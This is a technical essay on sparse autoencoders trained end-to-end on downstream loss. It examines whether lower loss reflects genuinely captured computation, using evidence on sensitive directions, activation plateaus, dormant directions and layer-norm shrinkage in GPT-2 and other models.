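Compute recovered is difficult to calculate for most open models because it requires a curve of loss against compute for models of the same family. It also shares a weakness of CE loss, which measures how well the model predicts the text, not how closely it matches the original model. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on activations from whichever layer mattered most for each prediction. With the SAE's output substituted in, a small Llama model's CE loss was 0.20 lower than the original's, a loss recovered of 103%. Yet the KL divergence from the original model was 495 on the paper's scale, against 109 for an ordinary TopK SAE. When they fine-tuned the SAE with a KL term, the divergence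 dropped to 98 and the CE loss rose to 0.07 above the original's. An SAE that improves a model's predictions has changed the model's behaviour, so a CE loss increase near or below zero does not show that the SAE has captured what the model does.

### New features or a simple correction

Whether a smaller loss gap counts as removing unexplained computation depends on how the SAE reduced it. The SAE may have learned features for computation that was previously in the error, or the new loss may have corrected slight, systematic inaccuracies in its existing features.

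A similar improvement is possible without changing the dictionary, which is one reason to suspect a correction. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the SAE frozen and adapts the model. A low-rank adapter replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices with few parameters. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, to bring the output with the SAE inserted closer to the original model's output. The main experiments used public SAEs for Gemma 2 and placed adapters only in the layers after the SAE. After training on 15 million tokens, the adapters had closed 30 to 55% of the loss gap.

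In these experiments, the SAE received the same activations as before, so the same features were active on the same tokens with the same strength. All of the improvement came from changes in how later layers processed the SAE's output. Adapting only the next layer achieved 88% of the loss reduction from adapting all later layers, which suggests the change is fairly simple.

Most of the improvement came from small reductions in per-token loss, roughly 0.01 to 1, and the loss rose on 37% of tokens. A newly learned feature would more likely produce large reductions on the few tokens where it is active, so the same breakdown would be useful for an end-to-end SAE.

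Some of the adapters' benefit may be unrelated to the SAE. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, they raised Gemma 2 2B's score from 50.9 to 52.1 with the SAE inserted and from 55.0 to 56.0 without it.

Karvonen found that corrections to the SAE's side of the exchange can be just as simple. He left a trained SAE alone and passed its output through a small linear map:

$$\hat a' = \hat a + UV\hat a$$

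where $U$ and $V$ are again thin matrices. This is equivalent to replacing every feature direction $d_i$ with $d_i + UVd_i$ and adjusting the constant vector in the same way. It cannot change which features are active, or how strongly, but it achieved about 60% of the improvement from full KL fine-tuning.

A rank-2 update to the SAE's weights closed more than half of the loss gap. Such an update can shift the dictionary's roughly 65,000 feature directions only within a single shared plane. This is far too restrictive to give thousands of features new meanings, although a similar update to the encoder could change which features are active.

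Zeng and colleagues reduced the KL divergence from 495 to 98 by giving the directions more freedom to change while freezing the encoder completely. Again, every feature was active exactly when it had been before.

The gains from these methods also overlap. After KL fine-tuning, adding a linear map or a small neural network brought little further improvement. Karvonen argues, partly from this result, that SAEs trained on squared error share a simple error. This is plausible, but the overlap alone is weak evidence for it. A fixed number of active features limits how well a dictionary can perform, and any method that gets close to that limit leaves little room for another to improve on it.

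It is unclear what the common error is. One candidate is shrinkage, in which the sparsity penalty makes an SAE underestimate how active its features are. This could help explain why SAEs with a sparsity penalty changed more than TopK SAEs in Karvonen's experiments. But shrinkage can't be the whole explanation, because TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty and their loss also improved considerably.

If the error is a distortion of features already in the local dictionary, the loss gap overstated how much computation that dictionary had missed. Correcting the distortion would let more of the model's behaviour run through features that people could already inspect, but it would not mean that the downstream loss had found missing computation. A shared correction might also improve the average prediction without restoring the original signal, in which case the computation would still be hidden.

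Full end-to-end training may do more than this. On Llama 3.2 1B, an end-to-end SAE eventually reached a CE loss of 2.67, while a TopK SAE with adapters on the model got no lower than 2.70. On Gemma 2 2B, the adapters did better, reaching 2.55 compared with 2.57 for the end-to-end SAE, though the end-to-end SAEs may not have converged. The weaker result for fine-tuning with 20 active features also suggests that full end-to-end training does more. A direct test would be to apply a rank-2 correction to the local SAEs for GPT-2 small and measure how much of the end-to-end advantage remains.

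### Scores that the training did not target

The comparisons so far use CE loss to evaluate end-to-end SAEs, which were trained to reduce a very similar quantity, so the results are open to the Goodhart objection. If Braun and colleagues are right that performance is the proper target, measures that the training did not optimise should also improve. Goodhart's law predicts that those measures will stall or get worse.

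SAEBench, a collection of SAE tests that Karvonen helped create, includes several such measures. Sparse probing checks whether one or a few features are enough to identify a concept, such as a person's profession. RAVEL checks whether changing certain features can alter one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, without altering other facts about it. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) delete features linked to a concept and measure the effect on simple classifiers.

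KL fine-tuning improved some benchmark scores and lowered others. For ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, Karvonen found substantial improvements in sparse probing and RAVEL but lower scores on SCR. The changes for TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent, with higher scores on SCR and TPP and lower scores on RAVEL. SAEs trained on the mixed loss throughout did notably worse than local ones on RAVEL, TPP, SCR and a test of whether specific features absorb the role of general ones. Their CE loss was similar to that of the fine-tuned SAEs, so Karvonen suggests they may have found fundamentally different features.

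Many of these differences are hard to trust. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the SAEBench tests and recommends against using SCR or TPP at all. With 500 features deleted, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin also built artificial activations from known features and tested an SAE that matched those features exactly. At the standard setting, SCR ranked this perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones.

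The other tests are better, but their noise can easily exceed a small improvement. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. For sparse probing with one feature, the threshold is 0.035. The adapters in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* raised this score by only 0.028, from 0.732 to 0.760. The automated interpretability score fell from 0.832 to 0.830, well within its threshold of 0.016. The only other clear gains on SAEBench were on SCR and TPP. The thresholds come from a different SAE, so they are only a guide, but little of the reported improvement on SAEBench looks reliable. The paper also reports gains outside SAEBench, in steering the model by amplifying features and in general tests such as HellaSwag.

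The lower RAVEL scores of Karvonen's full end-to-end SAEs are harder to dismiss. One part of RAVEL, which measures how well features separate related facts, was among the few scores in the audit that could distinguish similar SAEs. Karvonen suggests the scores may be lower because training on passages in order puts neighbouring tokens in each batch, making it less varied. Increasing the batch from 2 passages to 32 made no significant difference when he fine-tuned SAEs. This is some evidence against his explanation, but he did not repeat the test for full end-to-end training.

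He also suggests that end-to-end features may be closer to what the model computes but less neatly separated into human concepts. SAEBench could not detect such an advantage, because its tests score features higher when they match concepts people chose in advance.

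## Directions that later layers barely respond to

A dictionary can lower its downstream loss by letting its error grow in directions that later layers barely respond to, without learning a new feature or correcting an old one. Braun and colleagues wanted some of this to happen, so in their second end-to-end version they left out the squared error at the SAE's own layer to let the SAE "clear out" features with no function. But the same mechanism can hide a computation, because a direction that has no effect on most text may still matter on some of it.

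### The cost of a small error

Suppose that an SAE's output differs from the original activation by a small error $e$ at one token. The later layers turn this error into a change $\delta$ in the logits, the scores that softmax converts into probabilities. For small errors $\delta \approx -Je$, where the Jacobian $J$ records how much each logit changes per unit of change in each of the activation's numbers. If $p$ is the original distribution over the next token, the KL divergence between it and the altered distribution is

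$$\text{KL} = \log \sum_i p_i e^{\delta_i} - \sum_i p_i \delta_i \;\approx\; \tfrac12 \text{Var}_p(\delta)$$

The terms proportional to $\delta$ cancel. What remains is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. The Fisher matrix of the output distribution, $F = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, expresses this variance as $\delta^\top F \delta$, so

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, e^\top G\, e, \qquad G = J^\top F J$$

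An error that raises every logit by the same amount doesn't change the downstream loss, because the probabilities stay the same. An error that only affects tokens with almost no probability has very little effect on the loss. An error has a large effect only if it changes the relative logits of tokens to which the model assigns substantial probability.

The sensitivity of a unit-length direction $v$ is $v^\top G v$. Squared error is the case where every direction has the same sensitivity. Near the original activation, the gradient of the KL term with respect to the SAE's output is $G(\hat a - a)$, which is zero when the error lies in a direction with zero sensitivity.

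Attention carries information to later tokens, so the full matrix adds up the effects on the current prediction and on later ones. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) used the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They pushed activations towards the concept "green" and estimated the effect on the probability of "green" as the next word. Pushing at the word "green", seven tokens before the last, had 3.2 times the effect of pushing at the last token. An error can likewise do most of its damage to predictions several tokens later.

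*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves the formula for steering, in which researchers add a vector to an activation to change a model's behaviour. The part the formula leaves out grows with the cube of the error's length. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that $G$ is the exact curvature of the KL divergence at zero error, although $G$ uses only first derivatives of the network.

End-to-end SAEs make large errors. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the plain end-to-end SAE's output is on average only 31% as long as the original activation, excluding the first token, so the error must average at least 69% of the activation's length. Layer normalisation can undo some of this shrinkage. The formula explains why training tolerates some errors, but with errors this large it may be badly wrong about how much the final error affects the loss.

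### A rare exception in a large direction

Suppose two directions, A and B, vary independently and their effects on the logits do not interact. Dropping a direction means replacing the activation's value along it with its average.

| Direction | Variance | Sensitivity | MSE if dropped | KL if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.01 | 9 | 0.045 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The last column is half the variance times the sensitivity. A dictionary with room for only one direction keeps A under the local loss and B under the downstream loss. Dropping A gives a KL divergence of 0.045, which means that tokens sampled from the original model lose about 4% of their probability on average (geometric mean). Dropping B gives a KL of 2, a loss of 86%, so B is clearly the better one to keep.

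Now let A's sensitivity rise to 0.4 on one input in a thousand. Direction A might track how deeply brackets are nested, which matters in source code and almost nowhere in ordinary prose. If its variance is the same on those inputs, the average KL from dropping A becomes

$$0.999 \times 0.045 + 0.001 \times 1.8 \approx 0.047$$

The average barely changes, but on the rare inputs, one in every thousand, the KL is 1.8 and the expected tokens keep only about a sixth of their probability. The dictionary has therefore hidden a computation on those inputs, even though it has only discarded A on the rest.

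Training might add a feature for the exception. The feature would reduce the loss by up to 1.8 each time it fired and incur the sparsity penalty only then, so its rarity alone would not make the penalty outweigh the benefit. But the dictionary has a fixed size, and this feature would lower the average loss by at most 0.0018, less than a feature that reduces the loss by just 0.1 on one input in fifty. The encoder would also have to detect the rare inputs from the activation at its own layer, before the later layers have processed it.

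The local loss looks wasteful in this example, but a dictionary trained on it would keep A and preserve the rare computation by accident.

### How few directions matter

Real models have a very uneven $G$. Wang and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the eigenvalues of $G$ (the sensitivities along its principal directions) fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. The effective number of sensitive directions was between 2% and 17% of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer.

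Shafran and Geva measured the same matrix in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They calculated the effective number of directions from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ as

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

which equals $k$ if $k$ directions are equally sensitive and the rest have no effect. The median was 23 to 47 directions, or about 1% of the residual stream. They also checked the formula by moving activations along 64 random directions at 14 strengths, from 0.3 to 128, and the predicted KL closely matched the actual KL. This is reassuring about random changes, whose length falls almost entirely in insensitive directions. The errors of a trained SAE are a harder case.

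The sensitive directions also depend on the text. For each of 50 concepts, Shafran and Geva computed the direction that would most increase the probability of related words in a given context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction taken from one context and used in another kept at most 40% of its alignment with the concept, and less than 10% in early layers. Later layers may therefore barely respond to a direction on most text but respond strongly to it on a small fraction. These experiments do not measure how often this happens.

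Later layers seem to make little use of some of the information in an activation. Shafran and Geva trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from an activation, and then restricted them to the 128 most sensitive directions. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering with the probes' directions improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. The unrestricted probes had picked up signals that predict the concept but hardly affect the output. A dictionary could drop these signals with little effect on the output for the text tested, even though a probe could use them to detect the concept.

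### The largest direction before layer 10

The direction that Braun and colleagues examined before layer 10 of GPT-2 small resembles direction A. It has the most variance of any direction, and their second end-to-end version mostly loses it after the first token, yet scrambling it there in the original model gave a KL divergence of only 0.01. At each token $i$ after the first, the intervention was

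$$a_i \leftarrow a_i - P a_i + P a'_j$$

Here $P$ projects an activation onto the direction, and $a'_j$ is the activation from a different text at some token after the first. Only the component of $a_i$ along the direction changes.

On ordinary web text, this is discarding rather than hiding, because the original network gave almost the same predictions with the wrong values in place. The local SAE has 593 features that point partly away from this direction, so it seems to devote some of their capacity to something of little use, although nobody deleted these features to see what else they did.

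However, most of the direction's variance comes from extreme values at the first token, which the experiment left alone. The KL depends on sensitivity times the squared size of the change, so it may have been low because there was little variation left to scramble. Braun and colleagues showed that the remaining variation is harmless, which is enough to justify dropping it, but later layers could still be quite sensitive to larger changes along the direction.

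An average KL of 0.01 could also come from a KL of 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest. The activations have smaller outliers along this direction at the markers that separate documents. If the model uses those outliers to detect the start of a new document, the effect on those few tokens would barely change an average over all tokens. The KL for each type of token, or for the worst-affected tokens, would be more informative.

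This finding concerns one direction out of 768, so it does not show that the rest of the error is harmless. After the first token, the end-to-end SAE's outputs at this layer were on average 32% as long as the originals, so it had changed a great deal besides this component. Its training also penalized errors at later layers, but with a coefficient of 0.05, compared with 2.5 at layers 2 and 6.

### SAE errors against random ones

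A whole error can be judged against other changes of the same length. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with the outputs of conventionally trained SAEs and, separately, with random points at the same distance from the original activations. Over 2 million tokens, the SAE outputs raised the KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. The gap remained when he replaced the activation at only one token in each passage, so it did not come from related errors building up across tokens. Gurnee called these errors pathological because they seemed to fall in especially harmful directions.

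The unevenness of $G$ suggests a less worrying explanation. A random change of length $\epsilon$ spreads over all $d$ dimensions and costs about $\tfrac12 \epsilon^2\, \text{tr}(G)/d$ on average. If changes instead follow a covariance matrix $C$, the cost is roughly

$$\tfrac12\, \epsilon^2\, \frac{\text{tr}(GC)}{\text{tr}(C)}$$

When activations vary more along sensitive directions than along insensitive ones, almost any realistic change to an activation would do more harm than a uniformly random one, even without a flaw specific to SAEs.

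In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) had already tried a more realistic comparison, moving the original activation towards random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. But this also removes part of the original activation, which is damaging in itself.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) removed this flaw by using the difference between two randomly generated activations with realistic covariance, so the direction didn't depend on the original activation. Compared with this baseline, the errors of conventional SAEs were no longer unusually harmful. At layer 6, SAEs across a range of L0 values had nearly the same KL as the baseline, but the gap was larger at some other layers. The results hardly changed when the differences were between real activations instead of generated ones. Heimersheim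 has since said he is less confident in the earlier finding that directions towards real activations are especially sensitive.

At layer 6, a local SAE's error affects the model's output about as much as an ordinary change to the activations of the same length. Training on a downstream loss can therefore reduce this effect a lot without making the error any shorter, by moving it into directions that later layers barely respond to.

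Lee and Heimersheim tested this on the SAEs of Braun and colleagues. For each token, they moved the original activation in the direction of the SAE's output, by lengths from 0 to 101. For comparison, two real activations at this layer are 81.6 apart on average. The curves for local SAEs stayed close to the realistic baseline. The curves for both kinds of end-to-end SAE stayed low until a length of about 50, then rose steeply.

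Training should produce the low part of each curve, because the SAE's output lies on this line and the loss penalises any KL there. The steep part is more informative, because it shows that the errors have little effect only within a certain range. If the later layers did not respond to these directions at all, the curves would stay low however far the activation moved. Each curve averages over tokens whose errors have different lengths, so at any given length it mixes points short of the SAE's output with points beyond it. The average curve therefore cannot show how close a typical output lies to the steep part.

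Lee and Heimersheim also moved activations along the directions of features that were not active in the passage. Among SAEs with an L0 of about 30, the features of the plain end-to-end SAE had the least effect on the output, which counts against the idea that end-to-end training gives its features to the most sensitive directions. They suggest that this SAE's directions are spread more evenly through activation space and so resemble random ones. Testing inactive features may also partly explain the result. If sensitivity depends on context, as Shafran and Geva found, a feature could have a large effect on the text where it normally fires and little effect elsewhere. Matching the SAEs on L0 is also debatable, since end-to-end SAEs explain more of the model's performance at the same L0.

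### What a flat stretch along one line shows

A KL curve that starts flat is weak evidence that the model ignores a direction. The quadratic formula also gives a curve that looks flat near zero, because at a quarter of the full length the KL is only a sixteenth of its final value. One has to show that the curve is flatter than the curve for a comparable change.

Real activations also sit on plateaus, where small changes in most directions have little effect. Heimersheim and Mendel rotated activations near the start of GPT-2 small towards random ones, keeping their length fixed. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a random activation with realistic covariance, the output changed immediately. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found similar regions in larger models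 but not in untrained ones, and the boundaries sharpened as training continued. The flat start of an end-to-end SAE's curve may therefore reflect a plateau around the activation as well as the direction in which the SAE changes it. Local SAEs' curves start from the same activations but rise sooner, which suggests that the direction matters too.

Sensitivity at the original activation does not show where the plateau ends. In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) moved gradually between activations from two prompts that differed only in their last word. In their main GPT-2 Large example, the output stayed close to one prompt's output for much of the way, then switched abruptly to the other's. The switch became sharper with each layer. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. The MLPs' Jacobians were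 small on the plateaus and spiked at the boundary.

An SAE could therefore place its output just inside a boundary and still have a low KL. Deleting a feature or amplifying it slightly could then push the activation across it and cause a large change that had little to do with that feature's normal role. Nobody seems to have checked whether end-to-end SAEs do this.

Even a line that is perfectly flat can run through computation that the model uses. Suppose that two directions, $u$ and $w$, have equal and opposite effects on the logits. For an error with an amount $x$ of $u$ and an amount $y$ of $w$, the cost is

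$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, g\,(x - y)^2$$

where $g$ is the sensitivity of each direction alone. A dictionary with no feature for $u$ has an error of $x = 1$, which costs $g/2$. If it adds an equal error in $w$, the cost falls to zero. The combined error now lies in an insensitive direction, yet the model was using $u$ all along, and the dictionary still does not represent it. The local loss discourages this, because the second error doubles the MSE. The downstream loss rewards it.

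This is a version of the cancellation that Bushnaq and colleagues warn about, so Braun and colleagues' test would catch it only if $u$ and $w$ were resampled separately. With thousands of features, an error can be divided into parts in too many ways to test them all. A sensible start would be to resample the features that a local SAE has and the end-to-end SAE lacks.

The layers after the SAE also matter. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied how layers of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters stretch and compress the space around activations. Natural activations lay in separate basins, where the layers compress the space, divided by barriers, where the layers stretch it strongly. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance usually shared a basin. The height of the barrier between two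 activations alone distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with high accuracy.

If an SAE's output is in the same basin as the original activation, the later layers may correct the error and continue the original computation, which would make the error harmless. If the output is elsewhere but happens to give the same prediction, the computation may be different. The KL divergence is low in both cases, so distinguishing them requires examining the later activations.

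SAE outputs may benefit less from this correction than real activations do. Giglemiani and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from SAE features and found no plateaus around them like those around real activations. But these activations were invented combinations of features, and an SAE's reconstruction of a real activation could behave more like the real one.

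### Content that may only be noise

There is a good argument for discarding part of an activation. Under superposition, feature directions overlap, so each active feature produces a faint false reading of many others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes storing features in this way from computing with them. For example, a compressed activation might preserve a set of yes-or-no inputs, but a layer that works out which pairs are both "yes" must also keep the false readings under control. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) design networks with an error-correction step that stops false readings from building up over the layers.

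Heimersheim and Mendel use this theory to explain plateaus. Suppose that about 100 of 20,000 features are active and the network treats any reading below 1 as zero. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with any given feature by about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. A random change of length 10 then shifts a typical reading by about 0.36, which the network removes. The same change along a single feature's direction shifts that feature's reading by 10, which the network keeps.

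If models work like this, an SAE that reproduces every faint reading is reproducing interference. A downstream loss would correctly give that interference no weight, and part of the "dark matter" in activations would need no explanation. This fits Gao and colleagues' suggestion that unstructured noise may cause the floor on reconstruction error.

The best direct test of the theory so far gives it modest support. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, reasoned that a network which corrects errors should respond more to a single feature than to a mixture of two. They moved activations along pairs of directions and measured how far each had to go to cause a set amount of change in a late layer. If $x$ and $y$ are the distances moved along the two directions, each divided by the distance needed along that direction alone, the boundary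 follows

$$x^m + y^m = 1$$

When the exponent $m$ is 2, the quadratic case, mixtures are as effective as single directions. A quadratic form cannot favour more directions than the space has dimensions, so it cannot produce the kind of error correction that superposition requires.

Concept directions such as the difference between matched masculine and feminine sentences, which probably resemble features, had a median exponent of 2.30 in Gemma 2 9B. The median was 2.19 for SAE features and 2.02 for random directions. The result for concept directions held in five other models, but the difference is small. Under the equation, an even mixture of two directions has to go $2^{1/2 - 1/m}$ times as far as a single direction to have the same effect, which is only about 5% further at an exponent of 2.3. With a completely separate threshold for each feature, it would be 41% further. Imprecise directions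 would lower the measured exponent, and the true directions in a small artificial network with known features gave exponents of 3 to 3.4. The real effect in language models may therefore be larger.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also allow that plateaus might be unrelated to superposition. Training may make models robust to small changes, or activations may lie on a curved surface to which later layers return them. Even for small networks, researchers disagree about whether the computation takes place in superposition. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes this dispute for a network trained to compute 100 features with 50 neurons. According to one analysis, the network mostly exploits a different shortcut.

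Even if the theory is right, what an end-to-end SAE omits may not all be noise. A weak reading can be a real signal from a feature that is strong on other data. The theory also predicts noise spread thinly over many features, whereas an end-to-end SAE's error can be more than two-thirds as long as the activation. Some of that length is harmless shrinkage, but the directions of the reconstructions are also noticeably less accurate than a local SAE's. Showing that the omitted content is noise would require adding it back to the SAE's output one piece at a time, or scrambling each piece in the original model, and finding that no piece matters even on the inputs where its reading is strongest.

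## Reaching the same output by a different route

When a dictionary drops something that later layers barely respond to, those layers compute much the same thing as before. Braun and colleagues were more worried about a dictionary that makes the later layers compute differently but still produce the right output. This can happen even when the weights are frozen. The simplest case involves only the length of a vector.

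### Shrinking the residual stream

In GPT-2, the attention and MLP parts do not read the residual stream directly. A step called layer normalisation first subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\text{sd}(x)}$$

LayerNorm then applies a learned scale and shift. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Multiplying $x$ by a positive number $c$ multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction almost equally, so $\text{LN}(cx)$ is almost exactly $\text{LN}(x)$.

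The sparsity penalty gives an end-to-end SAE a reason to use this freedom. If every feature activation halves, the penalty halves too, while the KL divergence may hardly change. Under the local loss, the same change would leave about half of the activation as error. Braun and colleagues compared the length of each SAE's output with the length of the original activation. These are the average ratios after the first token, for SAEs with similar CE loss increases:

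| Training | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| End-to-end | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| End-to-end, second version | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

The later layers do notice the shrinkage eventually, because each of them still adds its output to the stream at the usual size. Suppose the SAE gets the direction exactly right and only the length wrong, so that its output is $ca$. The next attention part reads the normalised stream and writes the same vector $w$ as in the original model. The stream is then

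$$ca + w = c\left(a + \tfrac{1}{c}\,w\right)$$

The next normalisation removes the factor $c$ outside the brackets, so the MLP gets the same input as if the stream had kept its length and the attention output had grown by a factor of $1/c$. For the end-to-end SAE, $1/c$ is 3.2 at layer 6 and 6.7 at layer 10, but for the local SAEs it is only 1.1 at both layers.

For example, take a stream vector of length 100 and an addition of length 20 at right angles to it. The addition turns the stream by 11 degrees. If the SAE has shrunk the stream to length 31, the same addition turns it by 33 degrees, and if the SAE has shrunk it to length 15, by 53 degrees. The later components then receive a vector that points in a noticeably different direction. This may be why the SAE at layer 10 shrinks its output the most, since only two layers come after it, so there is less computation to disturb.

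The last normalisation, just before the model's prediction, has a similar effect. Rushing and Nanda studied it in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), where they removed single attention heads and found that the rest of the model often made up for part of the loss. If $S$ and $S'$ are the final normalisation factors before and after the removal, and no other component reacts, the logit of the correct token changes by

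$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in what the head itself contributed to the logit. Say the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and its removal shortens the stream by 2%, so that $S/S'$ is about 1.02. The first term is then $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$. The logit falls by only 0.21, although the model has lost a contribution of 0.5 and computed nothing new to replace it. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of this self-repair to normalisation.

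An SAE that shortens the stream gets the same help on a larger scale. Later layers contribute more to the prediction, which can hide the loss of something the SAE's own output should have contributed. Whether this counts as a different computation is partly a matter of degree. A uniform 10% shrinkage hardly changes anything, but if the later layers count three times as much relative to the earlier ones, it is not obvious that the model is still doing what the original did.

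### Using a direction the model leaves idle

A dictionary could also write into a direction that the original model never uses but that later layers would respond to. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described this problem in a different kind of experiment, where researchers trained a direction so that copying an activation's component along it from one prompt to another would change the model's answer in a chosen way.

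Their example uses two perpendicular directions. The value along the first differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the model uses it. Changing the value along the second, which they call dormant, would change the output, but that value is the same in both prompts. Suppose prompt A has values 4 and 0 along the two directions, and prompt B has 0 and 0. Copying the whole activation from A to B changes only the first value, so the output stays the same. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between the two directions has a different effect. That component is $4/\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$ for A and 0 for B, so copying it gives B the values 2 and 2. The output changes because the dormant value is now 2, when it was 0 in both prompts.

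An SAE can do this even more easily because it detects a feature with one vector and writes it with another. Its encoder could detect a signal that no later layer uses, and its decoder could then write the feature along a dormant direction. If the signal happened to predict the next word on ordinary text, the new feature could replace a computation that the SAE had dropped.

Makelov and colleagues found the problem in MLP layers, whose wide hidden activations contain many directions that don't affect the rest of the model. They argue that the residual stream, where Braun and colleagues put their SAEs, is less prone to it. But in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), Tanyel and Ayvaz found evidence of the problem there too. They trained single directions in the residual streams of six small models. For comparison, they copied the entire state at the same place from one prompt to the other, which involves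 no training and so shows what the network itself passes on. Copying the state had no significant positive effect on the answer at 4,630 places, even in combination with another part of the same layer. At 3,720 of those places, directions trained to match the other prompt's next-token distribution still had a significant effect.

Most such effects were small. For directions trained with ordinary cross-entropy, the median was 4% of the effect of changing the whole prompt. But some were large. In a movie review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying one trained direction of the verb's state at layer 10 had 86% of the effect of changing the prompt, while copying the whole state had 9%.

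Much of this extra effect ran through attention. An attention head scores each earlier token and converts the scores into weights with a softmax, which is steep enough for a moderate change in score to redirect the head. Let $r$ be the direction and strength with which a head reads a token's state, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two prompts' states there. Copying the whole state changes the score by $r \cdot \Delta$. Copying only the best single direction changes it by

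$$\tfrac12\big(r \cdot \Delta + \|r\|\,\|\Delta\|\big)$$

to a first approximation. If the head reads none of the difference, $r \cdot \Delta$ is zero and the whole state does not alter its attention. With $\|r\| = 1$ and $\|\Delta\| = 8$, however, the single direction raises the score by 4. If the token had 2% of the head's attention, it now has 53%.

An SAE has to preserve the output rather than change it, so these results show what training on the output can exploit but don't establish what end-to-end SAEs do. No one has yet shown an end-to-end SAE using a dormant direction. The evidence that these SAEs reach the same output by a different route is less direct, and comes from the activations after the SAE and from comparisons between training runs.

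### Worse reconstruction at every later layer

Braun and colleagues compared the residual stream at each later layer with and without the SAE. Although the SAEs raised CE loss by similar amounts, the plain end-to-end SAE had a much higher squared error than the local one at every later layer. The result held for SAEs at layers 2, 6 and 10. They conclude that the activations take a different path through the network, so the model could be using different computations.

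The second step doesn't follow from the first, because the residual stream carries errors forward. Write $w^{(j)}$ for everything that layer $j$ adds to the stream in the original model, and $\hat w^{(j)}$ for what it adds when the SAE is in place. At a later layer $k$, the difference between the two streams is

$$\hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)} = -e + \sum_{j=l+1}^{k} \big(\hat w^{(j)} - w^{(j)}\big)$$

If every later layer writes exactly what it wrote before, the sum is zero, but the squared error stays at $\|e\|^2$ through the last layer. An SAE that discarded only useless information would also have this error at every later layer.

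Shrinkage alone guarantees a large error. If an output is 31% as long as the original activation, the distance between them is at least 69% of the original's length, or 48% of its squared length when squared. The first token's activation at layer 6 has a length of about 3,000, and the plain end-to-end SAE's output there is only 11% as long. If the averages include that token, it alone adds about 7,000 to the mean squared distance over a passage of 1,024 tokens. Two ordinary activations at this layer are 81.6 apart, or about 6,700 when squared. So one shortened token per passage could raise the mean squared distance as much as replacing every other activation with an unrelated one, even though normalisation makes much of that shortening harmless.

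To check how much of the error was due to scale, Braun and colleagues centred the activations for the layer-6 SAEs and scaled them to unit length before comparing them. This greatly improved the end-to-end SAEs' explained variance, but the gap remained and the curves kept much the same shape. The reconstructions therefore have the wrong directions as well as the wrong lengths. Some of this is expected, because the local SAE in this comparison has about two and a half times as many active features per token as the plain end-to-end SAE.

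Normalising does not remove the other harmless errors. If the SAE drops a direction that no later layer uses, the residual stream still points the wrong way at every later layer. Normalising also does not undo the indirect effect of shrinkage, because a later addition of the usual size turns a shortened stream more than it would turn one of normal length.

### Measuring what the later layers write

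A better test would compare $\hat w^{(j)}$ with $w^{(j)}$, the outputs of each later attention and MLP part, instead of the streams they add to, which removes the carried error from the comparison. If the outputs match, the later layers are adding the same vectors to a different stream. The test would also have to check how much each output contributes to the final logits, because a stream with a smaller norm changes that contribution even when the outputs are identical.

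Even if a later layer's output differs, the model may not be computing anything new. Rushing and Nanda describe MLP neurons that erase what earlier components wrote. When the earlier signal is missing, these neurons have less to erase, so their output changes but the resulting residual stream is the same as before. One could test whether a change matters by inserting a later layer's altered output into an otherwise normal run of the original model. If the prediction changes, the altered output has an effect that the original output did not, and other changes must be compensating for it when the SAE is in place.

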